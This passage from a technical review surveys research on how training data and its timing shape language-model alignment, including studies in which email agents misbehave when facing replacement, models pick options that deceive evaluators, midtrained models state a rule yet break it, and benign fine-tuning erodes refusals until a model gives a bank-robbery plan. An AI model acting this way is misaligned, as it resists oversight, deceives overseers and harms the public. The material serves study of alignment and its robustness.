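Both removal and addition helped, but addition helped far more. Combining them gave 4% on the first set of questions, and after post-training the combination was barely better than addition alone. Addition therefore provides most of the benefit without filtering out a tenth of the corpus, much of which is ordinary writing about technology.

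The team also tried midtraining on 881 million tokens of classic novels rewritten to include a kind and loyal AI. This worked much worse than using documents about specific dilemmas. The novels are mostly plot and scenery, and their AI characters rarely have to make decisions such as whether to deceive an evaluator. The dilemma documents were also much closer to the test, which may be the main reason they did better.

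### What remains after post-training

Every model then went through the same SFT and DPO. The table gives results on the questions with matching documents. The last column gives results with a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining data | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
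| Discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned AI, midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Aligned AI, last 1B tokens only | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned AI, last 1B tokens only | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

After post-training, and with the system prompt, the ordinary model was at 34% and the model trained on added documents about aligned AI was at 9%. So adding the documents lowered the rate further than this post-training did alone. Without the prompt, post-training made the model with the added documents slightly worse, raising its rate from 9.2% to 13.2%, possibly because the safety examples covered different risks from the test.

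The documents also work when added late. In the "last 1B tokens" version, the team trained a finished base model on 500 million tokens of the documents, mixed with an equal amount of replayed midtraining data. This used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as adding the documents throughout, and after post-training it did almost as well (15.2%, against 13.2% for adding them throughout). A billion such tokens cost about \$500 to generate, so a developer can try this cheaply on an existing model. Adding the same documents during midtraining worked less well, and the team has no clear explanation.

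A model trained on documents about *misaligned* AI throughout pretraining ended up better aligned after post-training than the ordinary model. This resembles the 4chan result, and Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. But when the model was trained on such documents only at the end of pretraining, post-training left it at 43% even with the system prompt. Simply keeping bad examples in the corpus is therefore an unreliable way to shape a model's dispositions.

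The average score on seven ability tests fell from 49% to 45% when the good documents were included throughout training, and to 47% when they were added late. Some individual scores fell by more. For example, the score on PIQA, a physical-reasoning test, fell from 66% to 55% when the documents were included throughout. A different ordering of the data may explain some of the decline.

The improvement survived further training on 728 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions, and the models stayed roughly as aligned as they had been after post-training. But it did not protect them against narrow harmful training. When the team fine-tuned the models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, all four became misaligned on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. One model trained on the documents about aligned AI recommended absolute censorship when asked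 what it would do as ruler of the world.

To prevent emergent misalignment, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, midtrained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that misbehave only in a special research mode. The mode was named by a token the model had never seen. They then trained the model on risky advice with a system prompt that placed it in this mode, and tested it outside the mode. On broad tests of misalignment, it misbehaved 17% of the time, compared with 41% for a model trained with the same system prompts but without the documents. It also kept harmless habits from the same training data, such as answering in German.

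The method didn't work reliably at 30 or 550 billion parameters, and prompts that resembled the training prompts could bring the bad behaviour back. Inoculation prompting, a simpler method, did at least as well. The developer trains the model with a system prompt that tells it to give harmful advice, then removes that instruction after training, so that the model is less likely to learn such advice as its normal behaviour. This needs no special midtraining, so there is little reason yet to prefer the more elaborate method.

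### How much weight the 45-to-9 result can bear

Tice and colleagues acknowledge most of their study's weaknesses. Each question has only two options and one turn, and the misaligned option is obvious enough that GPT-5.2 avoids it more than 99% of the time. Choosing the right letter is much easier than behaving well over a long task with tools. The models are small, and the team had the resources for only one pretraining run for each, so it doesn't know how much the results would vary with a different random seed.

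The second set of questions is also a weaker check than it looks. The team wrote no documents for it, so the models can't have simply memorised the answers. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets, and they share a format and many themes. The added documents may have taught the models what kind of answer people worried about AI safety approve of.

The study's 25-point gap is over a weak baseline and could shrink a great deal in a well-trained model. The post-training had no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples were not about deception or power-seeking. The standard OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, which had far more pretraining than the study's models, chose the misaligned option 8% and 13% of the time on the same questions with the same system prompt. Other tests of alignment documents in midtraining have had mixed results.

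Even with better tests, a more basic difficulty would remain. An AI that behaves well in a document might mean well, or it might be waiting to misbehave until nobody is watching. Training on such documents can't easily separate the two, just as chats about cheese couldn't show which value a model had learned. It might help to include documents in which an AI has a clear chance to misbehave unobserved, declines and explains why, but none of these studies tests that.

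### A policy for each kind of text

Removing dangerous knowledge from the corpus is the best-supported policy if the knowledge is narrow and most users don't need it. Removal is most useful to a developer who plans to release the weights, because it is the only safeguard discussed here that held up under long fine-tuning. A developer who keeps the weights private could filter the knowledge out and let trusted users look it up through the model in a restricted database. The model's ability to use text in its prompt then becomes an advantage.

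It is better to keep a moderate amount of toxic text in the corpus and label or rewrite it. The evidence comes from models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, so a developer should compare a few mixtures at small scale, testing the models after post-training and again after unrelated fine-tuning. Testing only the base models would favour the cleanest corpus, which was the wrong choice in these studies.

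The most promising way to shape a model's dispositions is to add documents in which AIs face hard choices and reason their way to good ones. Filtering out every mention of bad AI is expensive and has achieved less. The evidence for adding documents comes mainly from one set of small models, but trying it late in training costs so little that developers needn't wait for stronger evidence.

Some text belongs under two of these headings. An article on how developers read a model's reasoning to catch deception is part of the public discussion of AI, but a model may also learn from it how to avoid being caught. Tice and colleagues suggest that filtering such articles could still be worthwhile. These articles matter for their technical detail, so the policy for dangerous knowledge seems to fit them better.

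## When to introduce alignment data and whether it lasts

Good alignment data is scarce, so using an example in pretraining may leave one fewer for post-training. When the data is introduced can also affect how long the behaviour it teaches lasts. Customers often fine-tune a released model, and the developer may keep training it, so behaviour that looks secure at release can disappear later.

### Splitting a scarce dataset

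In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) studied this choice with models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on web text, post-trained it on a target dataset and then fine-tuned it on something unrelated. In the main experiments, the target dataset was text about music and the unrelated subject was chemistry. They measured the loss on music straight after post-training, to see how well the model had learned the subject, and again after the chemistry stage, to see how much it had kept.

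In one experiment, every 135-million-parameter model saw each piece of music text once. The team moved 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of that text from post-training into pretraining. Moving more of it made the immediate result worse but improved what remained after the chemistry stage. The pattern was the same for datasets of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split lies between the two extremes. The exact split depends on how the developer weighs the two results, because retention kept improving as the early share grew. A developer who will never train the model again has no reason to move any of the data earlier.

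The trade-off disappears if the developer can use the data more than once. In another experiment, models were pretrained on different amounts of the music text, then post-trained on all of it until they stopped improving. Their loss immediately after post-training was nearly the same, but models with more early exposure still forgot less. Two models can therefore perform equally well at release but differ a lot after a customer fine-tunes them, so a developer who tests only the finished model would not see the benefit of early exposure.

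The results at 1 billion parameters were mostly similar. Early exposure improved the balance between keeping the old subject and learning the new one when the target was music or the Tulu 3 instruction mixture, which includes chat, maths, code and safety examples. It made no clear difference to that balance for FLAN, an older instruction dataset, but it helped those models keep their general ability on web text.

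The team also tried adding replay and dropout to post-training. Replay drew 1% of the post-training data from the original web text. Dropout randomly switched off parts of the network during training so that it couldn't rely too heavily on any one part. In the smaller models, each improved retention further when added to early exposure. In the larger models, replay added almost nothing to retention of the target subject, even at 10%, though it helped preserve general ability. Dropout still helped with the target subject but often made the models worse on general web text.

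A test on a public model, OLMo 2 7B, supports the same conclusion. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned its SFT version on 52 million tokens of chemistry and measured how much worse it became on 50,000 of its own SFT examples. Among examples that the SFT model had predicted equally well before the chemistry training, it forgot those already familiar to the *base* model about a quarter as much as the others. This is only a correlation, and familiar examples may be easier to remember for other reasons.

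All these results measure loss on text, and the only later training was supervised fine-tuning. They don't show whether a model would keep refusing harmful requests, or whether the effects of early exposure would last through reinforcement learning.

### Why early learning might be harder to erase

To explain the effect, Feng and colleagues use the same kind of two-layer linear network that Springer and colleagues used for overtraining. Some of its features work the same way in every task. Others serve several tasks that need them at different strengths, and a few matter only for the target data.

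The network never learns features whose strength is below some threshold. If a feature has strength $\beta$ in the music data, and music makes up a share $\alpha$ of pretraining, the feature's effective strength during pretraining is $\alpha\beta$. If $\beta = 5$ and the threshold is 0.1, a music share of 2% is just enough. With no music in pretraining, the feature stays at zero.

In this network, a feature that is at zero when post-training starts stays at zero. Without early exposure to the music, post-training can therefore fit it only by changing features that other tasks share. The chemistry stage then changes those features again, which worsens the fit to the music. With early exposure, post-training can also use the music-only features, which the chemistry text doesn't change.

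Real models can learn new features in post-training, so the theory exaggerates the difference. In the theory, the music-only features are also safe only because chemistry never activates them. Fine-tuning a model to do the opposite of what its alignment data taught would probably activate the features that hold the alignment, so the theory doesn't imply that the alignment would last.

### Repeating a small dataset during pretraining

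Feng and colleagues used the target data at most once during pretraining, but they cite work in which mixing such data into pretraining also improved immediate performance. A developer who wants the data to fill a fixed share of pretraining will usually have to repeat it. If the data makes up 1% of a 200-billion-token run, training goes through a 300-million-token dataset about seven times and a 3-million-token dataset nearly 700 times.

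Repetition keeps lowering the loss on the training examples, but it also makes the model memorise them. A simple overfitting law treats the loss on new examples as the sum of the training loss and a growing gap:

$$L(T) = \big(A\,T^{-a} + C\big) + G\,T^{g}.$$

$T$ is the number of pretraining tokens, and the other letters are positive constants that depend on the model, the dataset and its share of the mixture. The part in brackets is the training loss, which falls as training continues. The last term is the gap between the loss on new examples and the training loss. The total is lowest when the two changes cancel out, at

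$$T^* = \left(\frac{aA}{gG}\right)^{1/(a+g)}.$$

For example, with $T$ in billions of tokens and the invented values $A = 2$, $a = 0.3$, $C = 1.2$, $G = 0.01$ and $g = 0.6$, the loss is 1.86 after 100 billion tokens, falls to a minimum of 1.85 at about 170 billion and rises to 1.90 by 400 billion. If the gap were three times as large, the minimum would come at about 50 billion. A mixture that suits a short run can therefore contain too much of the small dataset for a long one. It is also safer to add a very small dataset near the end of pretraining, when there is less time to repeat it.

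A larger model can memorise a small dataset more quickly when it trains on nothing else, so it may benefit more from having that data mixed with general text. Early exposure could also let a developer use a smaller model. By the FLOP estimates for dividing compute, pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens takes about $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs. Generating each token with that model takes about 4 billion fewer FLOPs than with a 3-billion-parameter one. If the smaller model is equally good at the task, the compute it saves matches the compute spent on pretraining it after about 300 billion generated tokens. A company that expects to generate far fewer tokens would do better to fine-tune an existing larger model.

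### When to start adding safety data

For safety data, starting as early as possible isn't always best. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the rewritten pages, refusal dialogues, moral education and warning tags from Maini and colleagues' work. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Some models got the safety data from the start, others got it after training only on safe pages for the first 20% or 60% of the run (120 or 360 billion tokens), and the rest trained only on safe pages throughout.

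The best starting point depended on which of two methods the team used to generate answers. Ordinary decoding samples each token from the model's most likely choices. Safety-aware decoding tracks ten possible continuations and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to a warning tag.

| Test | Best start, ordinary decoding | Best start, safety-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
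| After assistant training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on maths | About 20%, with 0% also good | 0% |
| Automated search for prompts that break the model | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

Later papers, including one by Feng and colleagues, cite this study as evidence that introducing alignment data earlier is better. Its results support that in most tests with safety-aware decoding, but not with ordinary decoding, which most developers use. Under ordinary decoding, the base models trained only on safe pages were the least safe, which is consistent with the earlier evidence against simply removing harmful text.

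Safety-aware decoding benefits from an early start, probably because it works only if the warning tag reliably predicts harmful text, and a model that sees the tag from the beginning has longer to learn that link. When Sam and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, safe and unsafe text were easiest to separate in the models that had tags from the start. Korbak and colleagues also found that their "good" and "bad" markers worked better when used throughout pretraining than when introduced halfway through.

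The reason a delay helps with ordinary decoding is less clear. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn safety more deeply once it has a stable grasp of language and general facts. Their experiment can't isolate this effect, because the models that started earlier also saw more safety data. But if only the amount of safety data mattered, the models that started earliest should have done best in every comparison.

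Introducing alignment data early did little harm. Average scores on seven ability tests were 37.2% when the data was introduced at the start of pretraining, 36.7% when it was introduced 20% of the way through, and 35.6% at 60%. Models that got the data early also refused slightly fewer harmless requests. The error bars on the safety results come from sampling the same models repeatedly, so they don't show how much the ranking would change with another pretraining run.

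### Elasticity

Introducing alignment data early may not help much if later training pushes the other way. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *elasticity* for a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour when further training disturbs its alignment. Elasticity is one possible explanation of which training stage has more influence.

The argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. An efficient code uses about $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token to which the model gives probability $p$, so a model that predicts its training data well can also compress it well. If a model of limited size has to compress a huge pretraining dataset $D_1$, a small alignment dataset $D_2$ and a little new data $D_3$ together, making room for $D_3$ means compressing the other two less well. Compressing $D_1$ even slightly less well affects an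 enormous amount of text, so the total compressed length grows less if the model sacrifices compression of $D_2$ instead.

Under the paper's assumptions, and leaving out constant factors, the changes satisfy

$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2,$$

where $|D_i|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta_i$ is how much the model's fit to it changes. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same force. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* trained on about 140 times as many tokens before SFT as during it. By this rule, a small disturbance would change their fit to the SFT data about 140 times as much as their fit to the earlier data.

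The theorem treats the three datasets as if the model learned them all at once, so it ignores the order of training. Feng and colleagues found that moving data from post-training into pretraining changes retention, which the theorem can't explain because the amounts of data stay the same. The theorem also assumes a particular statistical distribution for each dataset, which Ji and colleagues call its main theoretical limitation.

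They tested the idea in two ways. In the first, they fine-tuned three Llama base models and saved each at three points. They then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones, and later versions on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier outputs gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which they take as evidence that models resist moving away from pretraining. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The earlier versions' outputs may also have been easier to predict, which would lower the loss even if the models weren't resisting.

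In the second, more convincing test, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe answers or negative reviews. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples performed better at first, but their performance fell faster in the second round, and they ended up worse than models trained on fewer. The decline then slowed, as expected if the models were returning to their pretrained behaviour. The researchers call this effect rebound.

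Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, rebound was stronger in the larger models. It was also stronger in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining, over a range of 2 to 3 trillion tokens. A developer who relies on extensive pretraining to reduce the need for alignment data could therefore end up with alignment that is easier to undo.

But TinyLlama has only 1.1 billion parameters, so these checkpoints were trained on about 1,800 to 2,700 tokens per parameter. That is close to the range where OLMo-1B became harder to fine-tune. Longer pretraining may have made the weights more fragile without creating any particular tendency to return to earlier behaviour. The experiment also varied the number of tokens, not the variety of the text, so it doesn't show that *broader* pretraining increases rebound.

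### When fine-tuning contradicts midtraining

Elasticity suggests that the largest and earliest training stage should have the most effect on a model's behavior. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* describes experiments in which a tiny amount of late data had more effect.

The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign sea voyages to trading crews. To qualify under the clerks' charter, a crew must have enough skill, any required specialty and fewer than three voyages that week. The clerk must then choose the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, with further rules to break ties. A clerk could instead choose the cheapest crew.

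The team midtrained models on documents about clerks who follow the charter, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The main version used about 47.5 million tokens of these documents four times, for 190 million in all. After general assistant training, the team fine-tuned each model on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. The models could learn the task from these examples, but not whether the motive should be to follow the charter or to save money. The team then tested them on voyages where the two motives led to different choices. In a second version of the fine-tuning, 164 of the examples were replaced with ones where the clerk broke the charter to save money.

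| Model | Tokens of charter documents | Followed charter, no conflicting examples | Followed charter, 164 conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | None | 37% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million | 90% | 13% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 billion | 89% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 43% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 190 million | 75% | 5% |

Midtraining had a large effect when the fine-tuning examples fit both motives, but almost none after the conflicting examples. Using five times as many midtraining tokens barely helped.

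The 164 examples made up only 2% of the fine-tuning set, but they were the only ones that distinguished between the two motives, and all of them favoured saving money. The other 8,028 fitted both motives equally well. It is therefore reasonable for a model to learn to choose the cheapest crew, since that rule explained every example and following the charter explained only 98%. This is still a danger in practice, because 2% of a dataset like the one for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think would be about 45,000 examples, and a developer could easily miss a conflict among them.

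Chatting with the models would not have revealed the problem. With or without the conflicting examples, the midtrained GLM model recalled the charter about equally well and was about as likely to state a preference for following rules over making a profit. Reinforcement learning produced a similar mismatch between what a model stated and what it did, with a midtrained Gemma 4 model sometimes quoting the charter in its reasoning and then choosing the cheapest crew.

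The researchers also tested whether midtraining could teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. They fine-tuned the models on examples that clearly followed the charter but involved only five of its seven rules for choosing a crew. With or without midtraining, the models learned those five almost perfectly. On the other two, midtraining raised GLM's score from 19% to 53% and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. These are real improvements, but scores this low would offer poor protection if one of the omitted rules banned deceiving the user.

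When the fine-tuning was consistent with both motives, documents that included worked cases raised Gemma 3 12B's charter-following from 22% to 65%. Documents that only described the charter raised it to 37%.

Fine-tuning can weaken rules that are missing from the fine-tuning data, even when the data doesn't contradict them. The team midtrained models on an invented programming language, Python 4, and then fine-tuned them on code that used four of its special rules. GLM's use of four other rules fell from 75% before fine-tuning to 68% after 256 examples and 50% after 1,024.

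Midtraining was harder to override in a more realistic setting. The team repeated Li, Wichers and colleagues' experiment, in which email agents discover they may be replaced, and added fine-tuning examples that went against the intended behavior. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 32B.

| Opposing examples in fine-tuning | Misbehaviour without midtraining | Misbehaviour with midtraining |
|---|---|---|
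| None | 44% | 6% |
| 2% | 65% | 31% |

With 20% opposing examples, the midtrained model misbehaved 67% of the time, the same rate as the original assistant model. Qwen3 32B reached its original rate only with 80% opposing examples. Midtraining still lowered misbehaviour at every level the team tested.

The same researchers had less success with the cheese experiment, in which documents determined whether a model generalised a liking for cream cheese into thrift or patriotism. They tried both versions on six models and tested whether the documents and later chats had a stronger effect together than separately. The combined effect was clear in six of the 12 cases and marginal in a seventh.

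Most of these results come from one training run per setting, and the clerks' task is much simpler than real work. The team also used a short version of assistant training, and developers may have better unpublished methods. Even so, the experiments show that a model's good behaviour after fine-tuning on one set of well-behaved examples is weak evidence that the effects of midtraining will last after fine-tuning on another.

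### When ordinary training wears alignment away

Later training can weaken a value without opposing it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to show more concern for animal welfare. They trained one on about 2,500 synthetic documents, mostly in the style of reports and policy papers, and the other on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. An AI judge scored the models' answers to 26 questions about animal welfare.

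| Ordinary examples after the animal-welfare training | Documents | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a large advantage at first, but it was gone after 5,000 ordinary examples. The gap closed partly because the second model improved. Ordinary instruction training can raise scores on this test by improving answers in general, so the scores don't measure only concern for animals.

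The document version trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens and the example version on only 0.19 million, so this comparison does not show that documents teach values better than examples do. Both versions also started from a model that was already an assistant, whereas midtraining normally comes before assistant training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that this order may be why their effect faded, while Tice and colleagues found that theirs lasted.

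Some effects lasted longer. Models trained on the animal documents also showed more compassion towards humans than models trained on documents about urban density, and this difference remained after instruction training. In a separate test on base models, documents that presented compassion as a natural trait of AI assistants worked better than documents that promoted animal welfare without mentioning AI.

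### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. Feng and colleagues measured how well a model still predicts a kind of text, while the clerk experiments measured what a model does when two motives conflict. After training on the conflicting examples, the GLM model could still state the charter, so a test of knowledge would have suggested that the effects of midtraining had lasted. It may be that early training preserves what a model knows about good conduct, while later training determines whether the model acts on that knowledge.

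The later training also differed. Training on chemistry text shouldn't change how a model writes about music, but training on answers that are unsafe or violate a charter directly opposes the behaviour the developer wants to keep. Early exposure to alignment data can protect alignment from unrelated training without protecting it from examples that oppose it. The animal-welfare result lies in between, because training on ordinary instructions doesn't oppose compassion but does change how an assistant answers questions in general.

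Elasticity and the clerk experiments also conflict less than they first seem to. In both the rebound tests and the clerk experiments, the last examples directly about the behaviour changed it quickly. Under elasticity, a model should change faster when those examples push it back towards its default.

The clerk experiments are a rough test of elasticity. Without charter or profit documents, GLM chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's choice (55% against 37%), so choosing by cost was its default. Conflicting examples lowered charter-following by 77 points in the model trained on the charter, but lowered profit-seeking by only 46 points in a model trained on documents about profit, as elasticity predicts. In a comparison with 50 million midtraining tokens, Gemma 3 27B chose the cheapest crew even more often by default (66% against 26%), but charter-following and profit-seeking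 both fell by 54 points. Some models may be pulled towards their default, but the effect of direct examples is much easier to see.

### Where to put each kind of data

If customers are likely to fine-tune a model, its developer should put some of the data that teaches a subject or skill into pretraining. If the developer can reuse that data, it should also use the full dataset in post-training, which avoids most of the immediate downside of splitting the data between the two stages. The developer should add a dataset of only a few million tokens late in pretraining, when the model has less time to memorise it.

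Rewritten pages and refusal dialogues can be introduced about 20% of the way through pretraining if the model will use ordinary decoding. Warning tags should be included from the start if the developer plans to use them when generating answers. A developer who wants both options will have to compromise. The evidence for either starting point comes from only one size of model.

Documents that explain values fit best in midtraining or near the end of pretraining, where revising them requires little retraining. They should include worked cases, and documents about values the assistant is meant to hold should describe AI assistants. Developers shouldn't expect these documents to establish a rule that no later training example demonstrates.

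Demonstrations of required conduct belong in post-training and should cover every important rule. The developer should search the rest of the post-training data for examples that break those rules, especially in situations where following a rule means giving something up. Examples from these situations show a model which motive to follow, and a few hundred of them can outweigh a very large set of documents. Any later reinforcement learning or fine-tuning should also include some of the demonstrations.

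Before release, the developer can fine-tune one copy of the model on an unrelated subject and another on data that includes about 2% conflicting examples, then repeat the safety tests on both. The first copy shows how well the alignment survives ordinary fine-tuning, and the second shows how easily someone could reverse it, by accident or on purpose. The tests should make the model act in situations where following the rule has a downside, because asking it to explain the rule would miss the failure seen in the clerk experiments.

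## What over-specialised training damages and how to detect it

Fine-tuning can damage a model even when every training example is harmless. Narrow training can reduce a model's general ability, make its answers less varied, weaken its refusals of harmful requests, and make it behave worse on unrelated subjects. For example, a chat model that a law firm trains on contracts may score higher on contract questions but become worse at French, give nearly the same answer every time, or help someone plan a robbery.

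The score on the trained task doesn't reveal this damage, because it only covers prompts like the ones in the training data. Many different settings of the weights do equally well on those prompts but behave very differently elsewhere. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B to choose software tools for a user's request, using two combinations of learning rate and batch size. One version scored 1.03 points lower than the other, about one question on their 97-question test, but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities, so a developer who looked only at the task score would have chosen the more damaged version.

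### General ability

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a model uses the same weights for many things. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the direction in which the loss on the new task rises fastest, and $g_{\text{old}}$ the same for some older ability. Training moves the weights against $g_{\text{new}}$ by a small step $\eta$, which changes the older loss by about

$$-\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}.$$

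If the two directions conflict, their product is negative and the loss on the older ability rises. In pretraining, examples of that ability would soon push the weights back. Narrow fine-tuning data contains no such examples, so the damage can build up.

A model may still have some of the ability it appears to have lost. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning mostly changed which task a model inferred from a prompt and left the ability intact. Whether the ability remains matters for repairing the model, but users see the same wrong answers either way.

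Ouyang and colleagues reported a loss of this kind, which they called an "alignment tax", for InstructGPT in 2022. After RLHF, the model did worse on reading comprehension, common-sense questions and French-to-English translation, although mixing pretraining updates into RLHF recovered much of the loss. Later in 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF made small models worse on many tests but improved models of 13 and 52 billion parameters on questions asked without worked examples.

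More recent evidence suggests that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) causes more of the damage. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven chat models on mixtures of general data and specialist data from law or medicine. SFT caused the largest losses, while DPO caused smaller ones and sometimes reversed part of the damage from SFT. DPO is a different method from InstructGPT's RLHF, so these results don't show that the alignment tax reported for InstructGPT has disappeared.

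The choice of benchmarks can also hide a loss. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, and by 0.7% on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model follows precise instructions. But its multilingual performance fell by 16.4%.

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, researchers trained models on one of four customer tasks at a time and tested them on all four. On a scale from 0 to 1, training raised the score on the trained task by 0.32 to 0.66 for three of the tasks and barely changed it for the fourth. Training on any task lowered the scores on the other three by 0.05 to 0.44. As training went from one epoch to eight, scores on the trained task held steady or rose, even in the run where Qwen3 8B's IFEval score fell by more than half, so the task score alone would have given no reason to stop training.

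### Variety

Preference training can narrow a model's answers even when several are good. The RLHF objective balances reward against a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, and the policy that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. Suppose a model gives two ideas for a story equally often, and the reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.8. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first idea becomes $e^2$ or about 7.4 times as likely as the second, so the model gives it 88% of the time. At $\beta = 0.05$, it does so 98% of the time.

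A test that samples one answer per prompt would record this as an improvement, because at $\beta = 0.1$ the average reward rises from 0.90 to about 0.98. Reinforcement learning with a checker can have a similar effect even though every correct answer earns the same reward, because training most often reinforces the method the model already uses most.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that an RLHF model's outputs for the same input were much more alike than those of a model trained only with SFT. But the RLHF model also performed better on unfamiliar kinds of input. In Chen, Zheng and colleagues' run, pass@256 fell, which showed that long reinforcement learning on reasoning problems can narrow a model too.

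Less variety in a model's answers is harmless when someone wants the sum of two numbers, but it is a problem for brainstorming, generating training data and any later reinforcement learning, which needs different attempts to compare.

To measure variety, a developer can sample at least 16 answers to each of a set of open-ended prompts and group the answers that express the same idea. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, the effective number of different answers is

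$$\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

For the two story ideas, this falls from 2 before training to about 1.3 after it at $\beta = 0.1$. Both measurements must use the same number of samples and the same temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, because changing either can change the result. A person or a judge model should group the samples by idea, because counting different words would treat a paraphrase as a new idea.

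### Refusals

People can remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, either on purpose or by accident. Accidental removal is easier to miss because the developer has no reason to suspect the data.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models for one epoch on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and measured how often GPT-4 gave the answers its worst harm rating. The rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 7B Chat. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another ordinary dataset, caused somewhat smaller rises. Malware and fraud were among the categories where refusals weakened most.

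Newer models have the same problem. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. The table covers the seven models in their main experiment. Each was fine-tuned 15 times with LoRA, three times on each of five datasets, using only 1,600 examples per run.

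| Model | Compliance before fine-tuning | Fine-tunes with a rise of 10 points or more | Compliance in those fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34–59% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46–92% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18–24% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 12–48% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23–34% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 13–36% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13–22% |

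The type of data made a large difference. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 of its runs on these models. GSM8K's maths problems did so only in OLMo 2 13B, and a set of medical exam questions never did. When asked how to rob a bank, Llama 3.1 8B gave a numbered plan after Alpaca training but still refused after GSM8K training.

Fine-tuning on maths data can still make a model less safe, though. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after LoRA training on GSM8K, including in Llama 3.1 8B, the model whose refusals survived in Cao and colleagues' test. The results may differ because the two teams trained for different lengths or at different learning rates. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage.

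To find out what had changed inside the models, Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to separate harmful requests from harmless ones using each original model's internal activity, then applied them without retraining to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, harmful and harmless requests were about as far apart as before in every version, even one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others.

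These models apparently still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction had less influence on how their answers began. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the step between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. This explanation would also fit the earlier evidence that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. Nearly all of Alpaca's examples begin by helping, so they train the model to help at the point where a refusal would start. But Cao and colleagues didn't test whether the internal change causes the weaker refusals, and their classifiers were less accurate on requests from other sources.

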